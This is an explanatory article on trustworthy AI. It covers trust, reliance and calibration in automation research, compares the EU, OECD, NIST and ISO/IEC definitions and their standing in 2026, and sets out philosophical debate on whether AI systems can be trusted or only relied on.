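# Trustworthy AI and Warranted Trust in AI Partners

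## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean

Trustworthy AI is a term that governments, standards bodies and companies use for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people would be right to rely on. The word "trustworthy" comes from dealings between people, which researchers had studied for decades before anyone applied the word to software. Philosophers asked what trust is, management scholars asked why one employee trusts another, and engineers and psychologists asked why pilots and plant operators rely too heavily on automatic equipment or refuse to use it. Their work supplies most of the distinctions people need to assess a claim that an AI system deserves trust.

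### Three words that people often run together

Reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will do something. Someone who sets an alarm clock and goes to sleep relies on the clock, and an onlooker can tell this from the behaviour alone. The philosopher Richard Holton, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, holds that relying on something to happen only requires planning around the supposition that it will, so the sleeper can rely on the clock while doubting that it will ring.

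Trust is an attitude of accepting vulnerability to someone's actions because one expects them to go well. Parents who leave a small child with a babysitter trust the babysitter. Trust differs from reliance in how we see failure, since a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but a babysitter who walks out of the house betrays the parents. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, therefore describe trust as reliance plus some "extra factor", and philosophers disagree about what that factor is.

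Trustworthiness is the property of a person or system that makes it fitting to trust them, whether or not anyone does. A careful electrician who has just moved to town is trustworthy about wiring before any customer knows it, while a careless one with a pleasant manner may have many customers. Trust is therefore poor evidence of trustworthiness, and a survey in which most customers report trusting a chatbot does little to show that they should. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, note that policy documents such as the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI set conditions on the system, while research on users is about when and why people actually trust.

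People rarely trust anyone completely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X". A claim that an AI system is trustworthy is incomplete unless it includes what the system can be trusted to do.

### Why trust requires risk

The most widely used definition of trust in management research comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, and it holds whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

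Trust requires vulnerability, which means having something to lose. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, but this cooperation is no sign of trust because the employee has little at stake. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment and so keep bad news to themselves. Some risks also don't involve trust. A farmer who plants a crop gambles on rain, but this isn't trust because the weather is not a party to whom the farmer can be vulnerable.

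Trust is an attitude, and it exposes a person to risk only when they act on it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. A supervisor may therefore trust an employee enough to hand over a small account but not a large one.

Past some point, monitoring a system more means trusting it less. A law firm whose staff reread every clause an AI system drafts is exposed to very little risk from the system's errors. A year without mishap is therefore weak evidence that the staff can stop rereading, unless they kept count of what they had to correct.

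### Distrust and the neutral state

A person can lack trust in someone without distrusting them. In *Trust and Distrust*, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz remarks that he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues on financial planning. Distrust is a separate stance that typically involves insecurity, cynicism, contempt or fear, and there is a neutral state of wait and see between trust and distrust.

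Distrust also differs from not relying on someone. Katherine Hawley, another philosopher D'Cruz discusses, does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be insulting to say she distrusts them about this, since they never undertook to buy any. On her account, we distrust people when we believe they have a commitment but do not rely on them to meet it. D'Cruz doubts that this covers every case. Someone might turn down a newly qualified nephew as their lawyer because he is too inexperienced, even though he is fervently committed to the case, and it is unclear whether that is distrust.

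The distinction between distrust and neutrality matters in practice because distrust tends to spread. A customer who distrusts an electrician about the wiring probably suspects that he does not know the limits of his own competence, and will then doubt his word on the plumbing. Neutrality leaves people more open to evidence. It can also be the right attitude to return to when a person's good record turns out to come from a time when they had no feasible alternative to behaving well. The record then loses most of its value as evidence, but nobody has learned anything bad about the person.

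### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Some people trust more readily than others before they know anything about the other party, a trait that Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. Because propensity cannot explain why the same person trusts one colleague and not another, they attribute that difference to three characteristics that the person sees in each colleague.

Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a particular domain. Skill in one domain does not guarantee skill in another, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but not with the first call to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to help the trusting person for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough for integrity, since a person can be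 consistently self-serving.

Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee choosing a mentor to show how ability, integrity and benevolence affect trust. A mentor with ability knows the profession and the company's politics, and so could help the employee but won't necessarily do so. A reputation for honourable dealing suggests integrity. But the employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake to a mentor who has both qualities but no particular attachment to them, because the mentor might use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A benevolent mentor without ability may tell the wrong people and do real damage. A perceived lack of any of the three can undermine trust, though each is a matter of degree, and Mayer and colleagues don't specify how little of one is too little. They expect integrity to matter most early on, when third parties can vouch for it,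 and benevolence to matter more as the two people deal with each other directly.

The paper offers these claims as propositions to be tested, and they concern people who work together. Applying them to AI raises two difficulties. First, the model treats all three characteristics as perceptions, so it explains how trust arises, but a skilled impostor would also meet its conditions. Second, the definition assumes that the trusting person sees the other party as acting with a will of its own. Haritz and colleagues judge that ability corresponds reasonably well to a system's functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity do not fit easily with software that is not an agent in the human sense.

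### Trust in automation

In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See, engineers at the University of Iowa, reviewed research on autopilots, process plants and similar equipment. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished trust from reliance, which they treated as behaviour. Operators who trust a controller may still leave it off because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. People may even rely less on the agent they trust more. In one study that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated ones.

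In place of Mayer's three characteristics they set three kinds of information about a machine.

- Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including how reliably it does it. It corresponds to ability.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. It corresponds to integrity.
- Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent. It corresponds to benevolence.

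For a system that transcribes doctors' dictation, the error rate on past recordings is performance information, how it handles an unfamiliar drug name is process information, and whether its makers built it for clinical notes or business meetings is purpose information. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions of its own, and they attribute the purpose to its designers. Trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be volatile.

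Trust in automation can also draw on these kinds of information in a different order from trust between people, which usually starts with observed reliability and ends with faith in the other's motives. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. A supplier's brochure can create the same trust before a customer has seen the product perform.

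Another study in their review, by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, directly compared trust in machines with trust in people. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted handovers to the machine more strongly than handovers to the supposed human, which also depended on how participants thought others saw them. One explanation is that operators feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

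Later writers most often cite Lee and See for the idea of calibrated trust, which is trust whose level matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust. Lee and See call trust below it "distrust", but "undertrust" is clearer because it avoids confusion with the suspicious attitude that D'Cruz describes. Trust can also reflect differences in capability more or less finely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dictation system transcribes 99 words in 100 correctly but produces an acceptable summary only 80 times in 100. A doctor who trusts both functions equally has trust of low functional specificity. If an update raises the figure for summaries to 95 in 100 and the doctor's trust barely changes, that trust has poor resolution. Trust with high temporal specificity would drop when the doctor walks from a quiet office into a noisy ward, and recover afterwards.

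Lee and See's diagram of calibration simplifies by putting capability and trustworthiness on a single axis. This is reasonable for an autopilot, but less so for a capable system that serves its supplier's interests against the user's. That possibility falls under purpose, and no measure of capability would reveal it.

### Misuse and disuse

Poorly calibrated trust causes harm through people's behaviour. The standard terms for this behaviour, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. (In debates about AI, "misuse" often means malicious use, but the older sense does not imply malice.) Both terms describe patterns of use, whereas studies of AI advice more often count single decisions. In those studies, over-reliance means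 accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

Lee and See give examples of both patterns. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

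False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and goes off wrongly on 1 per cent of healthy readings, and one reading in 1,000 shows a fault. Among 100,000 readings, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 faults but also goes off on 999 of the 99,900 healthy readings, so only about 9 per cent of alarms are real. Operators who start to ignore such an alarm are responding sensibly, but they will eventually ignore a real fault.

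Misuse should not be blamed on trusting people. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See suggest investigating whether highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. Parasuraman and Riley put part of the blame on designers who automate functions, and managers who install the automation, without due regard for the consequences for operators' performance. They call this abuse and argue that it promotes both misuse and disuse.

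### The four combinations

Trust and trustworthiness can each be present without the other, so there are four possible situations. Haritz and colleagues draw a similar matrix, following Lee and See.

| | The system is trustworthy for the task | The system is not trustworthy for the task |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | They gain what it can offer | Overtrust: misuse, and harm that they could have prevented |
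| People do not trust it | Undertrust: disuse, and benefits that they forgo | They avoid the harm, and still need another way to do the task |

Undertrust is not always the safe error. Haritz and colleagues point out that in medicine, rejecting a reliable system can itself cause harm. Whether undertrust or overtrust does more harm depends on the stakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office reads 1,000 contracts a year. Reading by hand costs £40 a contract and misses five harmful clauses a year, each of which costs £5,000, so the yearly total is £65,000. Two AI tools are free to use. The good one misses two clauses a year, which costs £10,000, and the poor one misses 30, which costs £150,000. Refusing the good tool therefore wastes £55,000 a year, and accepting the poor one wastes £85,000. If a missed clause cost only £500, reading by hand would cost £42,500 and using the poor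 tool £15,000, so the office should use the poor tool. Simply calling that tool trustworthy or untrustworthy would therefore mislead the office in one of the two cases.

In the bottom row, "do not trust" covers both neutrality and distrust. A neutral office will probably run a trial, while one that distrusts the supplier may never look at the system. In the top left cell, people may trust a trustworthy system by luck, because they liked its voice. This is why, on stricter accounts, trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

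### Questions to settle before relying on an AI

A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system, or weighing someone else's claim that it deserves trust, has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. Which definition of "trustworthy" does the claim use, and what does that definition leave out?
2. Can anyone trust this machine, or only rely on it, and which people stand behind it?
3. What exactly should the system do, in what setting, and would trust in it fall if it got worse?
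4. What do tests and its past performance show about that task?
5. Do its explanations report what actually produced its output?
6. Who has audited or certified it, against what standard, and what does the law require of the supplier?
7. How much of the confidence it inspires comes from its manner?
8. Do its users follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?
9. If they do not, what would help them?
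10. How much may it do on its own, with what access, and who can stop it?

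## Choosing among the official definitions of trustworthy AI

When a supplier claims that an AI system is trustworthy, the buyer first needs to know which definition the supplier is using. The four main official definitions come from an expert group that advised the European Commission; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and two international standards bodies that work together, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). A system can meet one definition but not another, because they were written for different readers.

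### Who wrote the definitions, and for whom

The European expert group wrote for the people who build and run AI systems. It presented its guidelines in April 2019, after a public consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust. Each of the three is necessary and none is sufficient, in the wording of the guidelines that The IT Law Wiki reproduces. The group then broke them down into seven requirements:

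- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data, and controls its quality and who has access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI, and can get an explanation suited to them.
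- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and does not ruin their surroundings.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

To help developers apply the requirements, the group tested a checklist with volunteers in the second half of 2019 and published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. ALTAI is a self-assessment, so a supplier can complete it without anyone else checking the answers. The answers are still worth asking for, since a supplier who never planned for failures will struggle to describe a fallback plan.

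The OECD wrote its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mainly for governments. The document has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for national policy, such as investing in research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment but take on no legal duty. The OECD is open about its economic aims. It calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and hopes that companies will compete on trustworthiness. The first principle, on inclusive growth and well-being, makes sense as a goal for a country, but an office manager could hardly use it to test a contract-reading tool.

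NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, buy or use AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition and the base for the others. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A system that protects privacy and explains its outputs clearly but gives wrong answers therefore does not meet the necessary condition.

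In 2019, a group within ISO/IEC's joint committee on information technology gathered material from many standards projects and looked for what their uses of "trustworthiness" had in common (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary, accordingly defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The vocabulary covers all information technology and applies to organisations and data as well as products. It lists 15 characteristics of trustworthiness, but only as examples, because the ones that matter vary with the product and the setting. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on AI uses the same definition, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*.

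The four definitions also differ in what it takes to meet them. NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement and, in its *Measure* guidance, tells organisations to document any characteristic they will not or cannot measure.

| Who defines it | For whom | Criteria | What would count as meeting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group advising the European Commission | Developers and deployers of AI | Lawful, ethical and robust, divided into seven requirements | The developer's or deployer's own answers to the ALTAI checklist |
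| OECD | Governments, and everyone who builds or runs AI | Five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | There is no test; governments promise to do their best to carry the principles out |
| NIST | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Seven characteristics, with "valid and reliable" as the base | Results that reach thresholds the organisation chose for its own use, and a record of what it did not measure |
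| ISO/IEC | Anyone who describes or judges an IT product, service or organisation | Whatever the stakeholders expect, with 15 characteristics as examples | Objective evidence that the system meets those expectations |

### Where the lists differ

The lists that come with the four definitions all mention safety, security, robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability in some form. Three of them also include fairness. The fourth, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, has 15 characteristics, including usability and authenticity but not fairness or explainability. These 15 are only examples, so stakeholders who expect fairness can add it, but a supplier who tests only for the listed characteristics will not test for fairness.

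The European guidelines list human control as their first requirement, and ISO/IEC lists it as "controllability". The OECD treats it as one of the safeguards that protect human rights. NIST mentions the ability to shut down a system or intervene in it, but as a way to keep the system safe rather than as its own characteristic. Only the European guidelines and the OECD principles make effects on society and the environment a separate criterion.

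The gap that matters most to a buyer is that the official lists include little about a system's purpose. Lee and See, engineers who studied trust in automation, held that people need to know a machine's purpose as well as its performance and process. The European guidelines include transparent business models, and the OECD wants AI to benefit people, but none of NIST's seven characteristics directly concerns whose interests the system serves. A shopping assistant could be accurate, secure and clear about how it ranks products, yet slightly favour those that earn its maker a commission. It could still do well on most of NIST's list, so the buyer has to ask about the commission separately.

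### What the criteria mean

The criteria are easier to tell apart when applied to a single system, such as a lender's tool for accepting or rejecting loan applications.

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A supplier's claim that the tool is "reliable" is therefore incomplete unless it includes a period and conditions, such as a year of ordinary consumer lending.

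The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". The editors took this wording from a standard that said "any" circumstances, which no real system could satisfy. If the lending tool works well in ordinary years but fails when interest rates double, it may be reliable under the stated conditions, but it is not robust. NIST adds that a robust system should keep harm to people low even in unexpected settings. The European guidelines use "robust" more broadly, to include security and the social environment, so a supplier who claims robustness could mean any of these things.

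Transparency is the extent to which people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs. NIST distinguishes transparency, which lets people learn what happened, from explainability, which lets them learn how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which lets them learn why it did and what the decision means for them. A rejected applicant might learn that software scored her application (transparency), how it combined her income and debts into a score (explainability), and that she fell short because her credit history covers only six months (interpretability). NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

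Fairness is the hardest of the criteria to define. NIST describes it as a concern for equality and equity that involves addressing harmful bias and discrimination, and accepts that standards of fairness differ between cultures and applications. Bias can arise without prejudice. If the lender trained its tool mostly on customers in cities, for example, the tool may misjudge farmers. Removing bias is also not enough to make a tool fair, because a tool whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be unusable for a blind applicant.

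ISO/IEC defines privacy as freedom from intrusion into a person's private life or affairs. The definition it borrowed covered only intrusion through "undue or illegal" gathering and use of data, but the editors removed that restriction. Under the wider definition, a lender could collect data legally and still invade someone's privacy. NIST points out that AI adds a particular danger because a system can infer things that a person never disclosed. The lending tool might infer from an applicant's shopping that she is pregnant.

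Accountability means being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. ISO/IEC distinguishes two senses. For a computer system, accountability means that each action can be traced to whoever or whatever performed it. In governance, it is an organisation's obligation to account for what it does and accept responsibility. A lender that keeps perfect records of its AI tool's decisions has the first kind, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected needs the second, so that someone will correct the mistake.

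### When two criteria conflict

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its tool is fair to a small ethnic minority. In this example, which uses invented figures, it runs the tool on the records of 10,000 past borrowers who all repaid their loans, 200 of whom belong to the minority. The tool would have rejected 30 of the 200 minority borrowers (15 per cent) and 980 of the other 9,800 (10 per cent). Since all these people repaid, every rejection is a mistake, and the tool makes this mistake 1.5 times as often with the minority.

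Suppose a separate company holds the records and protects the borrowers by adding a random number between −10 and +10 to each count before the lender sees it. This makes it harder to work out from the totals whether the tool rejected any particular person. The change hardly affects the majority's figure, which will be between 970 and 990, still about 10 per cent. The minority's figure could be anywhere from 20 to 40, which is 10 to 20 per cent, so the lender might conclude that its tool rejects the minority at the same rate as the majority, or twice as often. If the random number were never larger than 2, the lender would see between 14 and 16 per cent and would notice the gap, but the borrowers would have less protection.

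NIST describes this kind of conflict in general terms. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects decisions about fairness. NIST says that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to settle it, because that depends on the values at stake. It advises organisations to settle trade-offs openly and be able to justify the result. The OECD holds that its principles are complementary and belong together, but this does not rank them. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) notes that the European guidelines also discuss how to reconcile competing requirements. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the lender has to satisfy both past borrowers, who expect confidentiality, and new applicants, who expect equal treatment.

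The lender has to make this choice itself, whichever definition it uses. A supplier that claims to meet every criterion should therefore be able to name at least one trade-off it faced and explain how it decided. If it can't name any, it probably didn't look carefully for them.

### Where the definitions stand in late 2026

The OECD has updated its AI principles twice. In 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI, and in 2024 it added passages on misinformation, environmental sustainability, and the ability to override or retire a system that misbehaves. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles, according to *Evolving with innovation* (2024) on the OECD's AI website.

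NIST is revising its framework, partly in the opposite direction. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The OECD, of which the United States is a member, had added misinformation and the environment to its own text only the year before. Official views of what makes AI trustworthy thus depend partly on who is in government. The instruction does not mention bias or fairness by name, so the seventh characteristic may survive in some form. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, so buyers should ask any supplier who claims to follow a "version 2.0" to produce it. NIST is also preparing guidance for operators of critical infrastructure and published a concept note in April 2026, according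 to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

The ISO/IEC vocabulary remains current, and ISO (2022) lists its periodic review as closed. The working group responsible for the vocabulary has since drafted a fuller overview of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, which had reached the ballot for draft international standards by October 2026. The group has also decided to set up a subgroup to look for vocabulary gaps between its projects.

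In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a series called "AI trustworthiness framework" at the Commission's request. They had earlier planned a single Part 1 covering the framework itself, logging, transparency and human oversight, but have since divided it up. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, still lists the earlier plan. Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026, covers only logging, the records a system keeps of its own operation. Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 3 covers human oversight, and the public enquiry on its draft ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A supplier who claims to follow "the European trustworthiness framework" may therefore be referring only to the part on logging.

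Another European standard, EN 18286 on quality management, already has legal force. The Commission announced its official listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Providers of high-risk systems who implement it are presumed to meet the Act's article on quality management. The standard covers how a company runs its processes, so a company can meet it and still sell a tool that does a particular job badly. Legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because such standards arrived late, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission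 for more transparency about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Whether a list can define trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that lists such as the European one give features that trustworthy AI typically has without explaining why those features make it trustworthy. A list of the signs of ripeness has the same limitation. Knowing that ripe peaches tend to be soft and fragrant helps a shopper, but someone who knows only these signs does not know what ripeness is, and cannot say whether a hard but fragrant peach is ripe.

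The disagreements between the lists support them. The European guidelines include environmental effects in trustworthiness, but NIST's characteristics do not, and nothing in either list could show which is right. A list also can't settle whether a system that meets six of its seven requirements is trustworthy. The lender in the example above has the same problem, since it knows that privacy and fairness both matter but not what they contribute to.

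NIST partly concedes this, warning that addressing the characteristics one by one will not ensure trustworthiness. It also offers a rough rule for combining them, which is that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". But finding the weakest characteristic means comparing privacy with accuracy on a common scale, and NIST does not provide one. NIST also accepts that the characteristics rarely all apply in the same setting. A spell-checker that cannot explain its corrections would score badly on explainability, and therefore overall, unless someone first decided that explainability doesn't matter for spelling. To decide that, they would need an idea of what trustworthiness is that doesn't come from the list.

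The ISO/IEC definition is a better reply because it gives a principle for deciding which characteristics belong on the list, namely that stakeholders expect them. But "expect" can mean either predict or demand. Suppose residents predict that their council's chatbot will be wrong half the time, and tests confirm that it is. The chatbot verifiably does what they expected, but nobody would call it trustworthy. The definition works only if expectations are what people are entitled to demand, and ISO/IEC does not say how to work out who is entitled to what. Simion and Kelp's own theory, which explains trustworthiness in terms of meeting obligations, is one attempt to fill that gap.

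Lists can be useful as reminders and prompts for questions without a theory behind them, just as pilots can go through a checklist before take-off without a definition of airworthiness. The expert group did design ALTAI as a practical tool. But the objection succeeds against lists as definitions, because ticking every item does not justify a supplier in announcing that its system is trustworthy.

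### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object to European policy for a different reason. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), they argue that the EU confuses the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers: prohibited practices, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk. The tier depends largely on what a system is for and how much harm it could do in that use, so it shows little about how well a particular product works. A shop's chatbot will usually fall under limited risk, where the main duty is to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. It can comply fully and still mislead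 them about refunds. AI in a medical device can count as high-risk because a mistake could kill someone, even if the device is very reliable.

The contract office in the earlier example shows the same difference. Its poor tool became an acceptable risk once a missed clause cost less, but the tool was no better at reading contracts. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish the two, since their model compares trust with perceived risk. If trustworthiness simply meant acceptable risk, the model would have nothing to compare with the risk.

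What counts as acceptable can also depend on who is judging. The OECD, for example, wants systems that pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks. A lender may find a 15 per cent rate of mistaken rejections reasonable, since it loses only some interest, while the people it wrongly rejects may lose the chance to buy a home.

Defenders of the Act can reply that a law has to draw lines somewhere, and that regulators can judge potential harm more easily than whether trust is deserved. The Act also reduces what people stand to lose by banning some uses and restricting others. This is a benefit, but it mostly reduces the need for trust.

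A stronger reply is that the Act, besides sorting systems by risk, sets requirements for the design and monitoring of high-risk ones, so compliance is some evidence about the system itself. The objection is therefore strongest for lower-risk systems, which face few or no such requirements. The objection applies much less to the expert group's guidelines, in which lawfulness is only one of three necessary components. Under the guidelines, a supplier that complies with the Act must still show that its system is ethical and robust.

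### Which definition to use

The ISO/IEC definition is the best starting point for a decision about one system and one task. Although it is vague about expectations, the buyer has to specify them to apply it. The lender would have to write down whose expectations count, what they are, and what evidence would show that the tool meets them. For instance, it might decide that the rate of mistaken rejections must not differ between groups by more than two percentage points, and that its staff will check this every quarter. The tool would fail that requirement on the figures above.

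NIST's list is better for catching omissions, since a buyer working from the ISO/IEC examples alone might overlook fairness. It suits organisations that can run their own tests and are willing to set their own thresholds. They should add a question about whose interests the system serves, and record which version they used while the revision continues.

The European guidelines suit public bodies and other organizations whose systems affect people who cannot go elsewhere. A benefits claimant cannot take her claim to a different government, so human oversight and redress matter more to her than to a customer who can change shops. A public body can use ALTAI to check its own plans before launching a system. When it buys a system, it should verify the claims in the supplier's completed ALTAI checklist.

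The OECD principles are most useful to governments that want their rules to fit with those of other countries. They are little help in choosing a product, because a government's commitment to the principles is no evidence that products from that country's companies follow them.

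## Deciding whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

All four official definitions assume that AI systems can be trustworthy. Some philosophers deny this. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, quote Thomas Metzinger, who worked on the European guidelines as a member of the expert group. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. His objection would therefore apply even to an AI system that never let anyone down.

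In an invented example, a skin clinic buys a system that identifies skin conditions from photographs and recommends treatments. It identifies the condition correctly in 96 out of 100 patients, compared with 90 for the clinic's doctors. Two creams work equally well for eczema, but one costs £15 and the other, which the system's maker sells, costs £60. The maker designed the system to recommend the £60 cream and did not tell the clinic. If 900 patients a year follow the recommendation, they spend £40,500 more than they need to, although the diagnoses are as good as the maker promised and the cream works. Doctors who found out would probably feel betrayed, but it is not obvious whether the system itself could have betrayed them or whether only its maker could.

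### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier argued in 1986 that goodwill is the extra factor that separates trust from reliance. She described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", a definition quoted in Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Someone who leaves a key with a neighbour knows the neighbour could rob her, but does not expect it because she believes the neighbour wishes her well.

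Some reliable people do not seem trustworthy because they lack goodwill. In an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him to behave but have no reason to trust him. Trust must involve more than relying on someone's goodwill, though, because, as Richard Holton pointed out, a confidence trickster relies on his victims' goodwill without trusting them.

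Katherine Hawley instead argued in a 2014 paper that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it, which mirrors her account of distrust. Motives matter much less on this view. Simion and Kelp (2023) explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that Hawley's later work treats people as trustworthy if they avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, whatever their reasons. Potter's employer could therefore count as trustworthy if he kept all his commitments out of fear.

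In a 1996 paper, Karen Jones kept goodwill as part of trust and added responsiveness. On her account, we trust people when we are confident of their goodwill and competence and expect them to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought" that we are counting on them. A friend who waters your plants because she knows you are counting on her is responsive in this sense, but a lodger who waters them out of habit is not.

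All three accounts apply more easily to the maker of the clinic's system than to the system itself. The maker lacked goodwill because it put its sales ahead of its customer's interests, and it responded to the clinic's dependence only by taking advantage of it. Whether the maker broke a commitment is less clear. If the contract promised only accurate diagnoses, the maker could claim to have kept its word. Hawley would answer that people also take on commitments by entering a role. A company that sells medical advice arguably commits itself to giving that advice for the patient's benefit, even if the contract doesn't say so.

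### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that nobody can trust an AI system and that "trustworthy AI" is therefore a mistake. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing can be worthy of trust unless people are able to trust it.
2. Trust is either rational (based on predicting what someone will do), affective (based on their goodwill) or normative (based on what they ought to do).
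3. Rational trust is really just reliance.
4. Affective trust requires someone who can feel, and AI systems feel nothing.
5. Normative trust requires someone we can hold responsible, and AI systems cannot bear responsibility.
6. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and the systems cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan accepts that AI meets the rational account of trust, because people can be confident in a system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But under the same account, the women in Potter's example would have to say that they trust their employer, since they can predict that he will behave. Ryan also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who notes that people who agree to a peace treaty may trust a party with a bad record. She adds that competent judges with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about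 whether to trust them.

Ryan holds that a program can imitate an emotional reaction without caring about its decisions, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. He also disagrees with the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that it would be unfair to blame makers for systems that learn and act in ways the makers do not fully control. Ryan replies that someone has to answer for the harm, and that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision.

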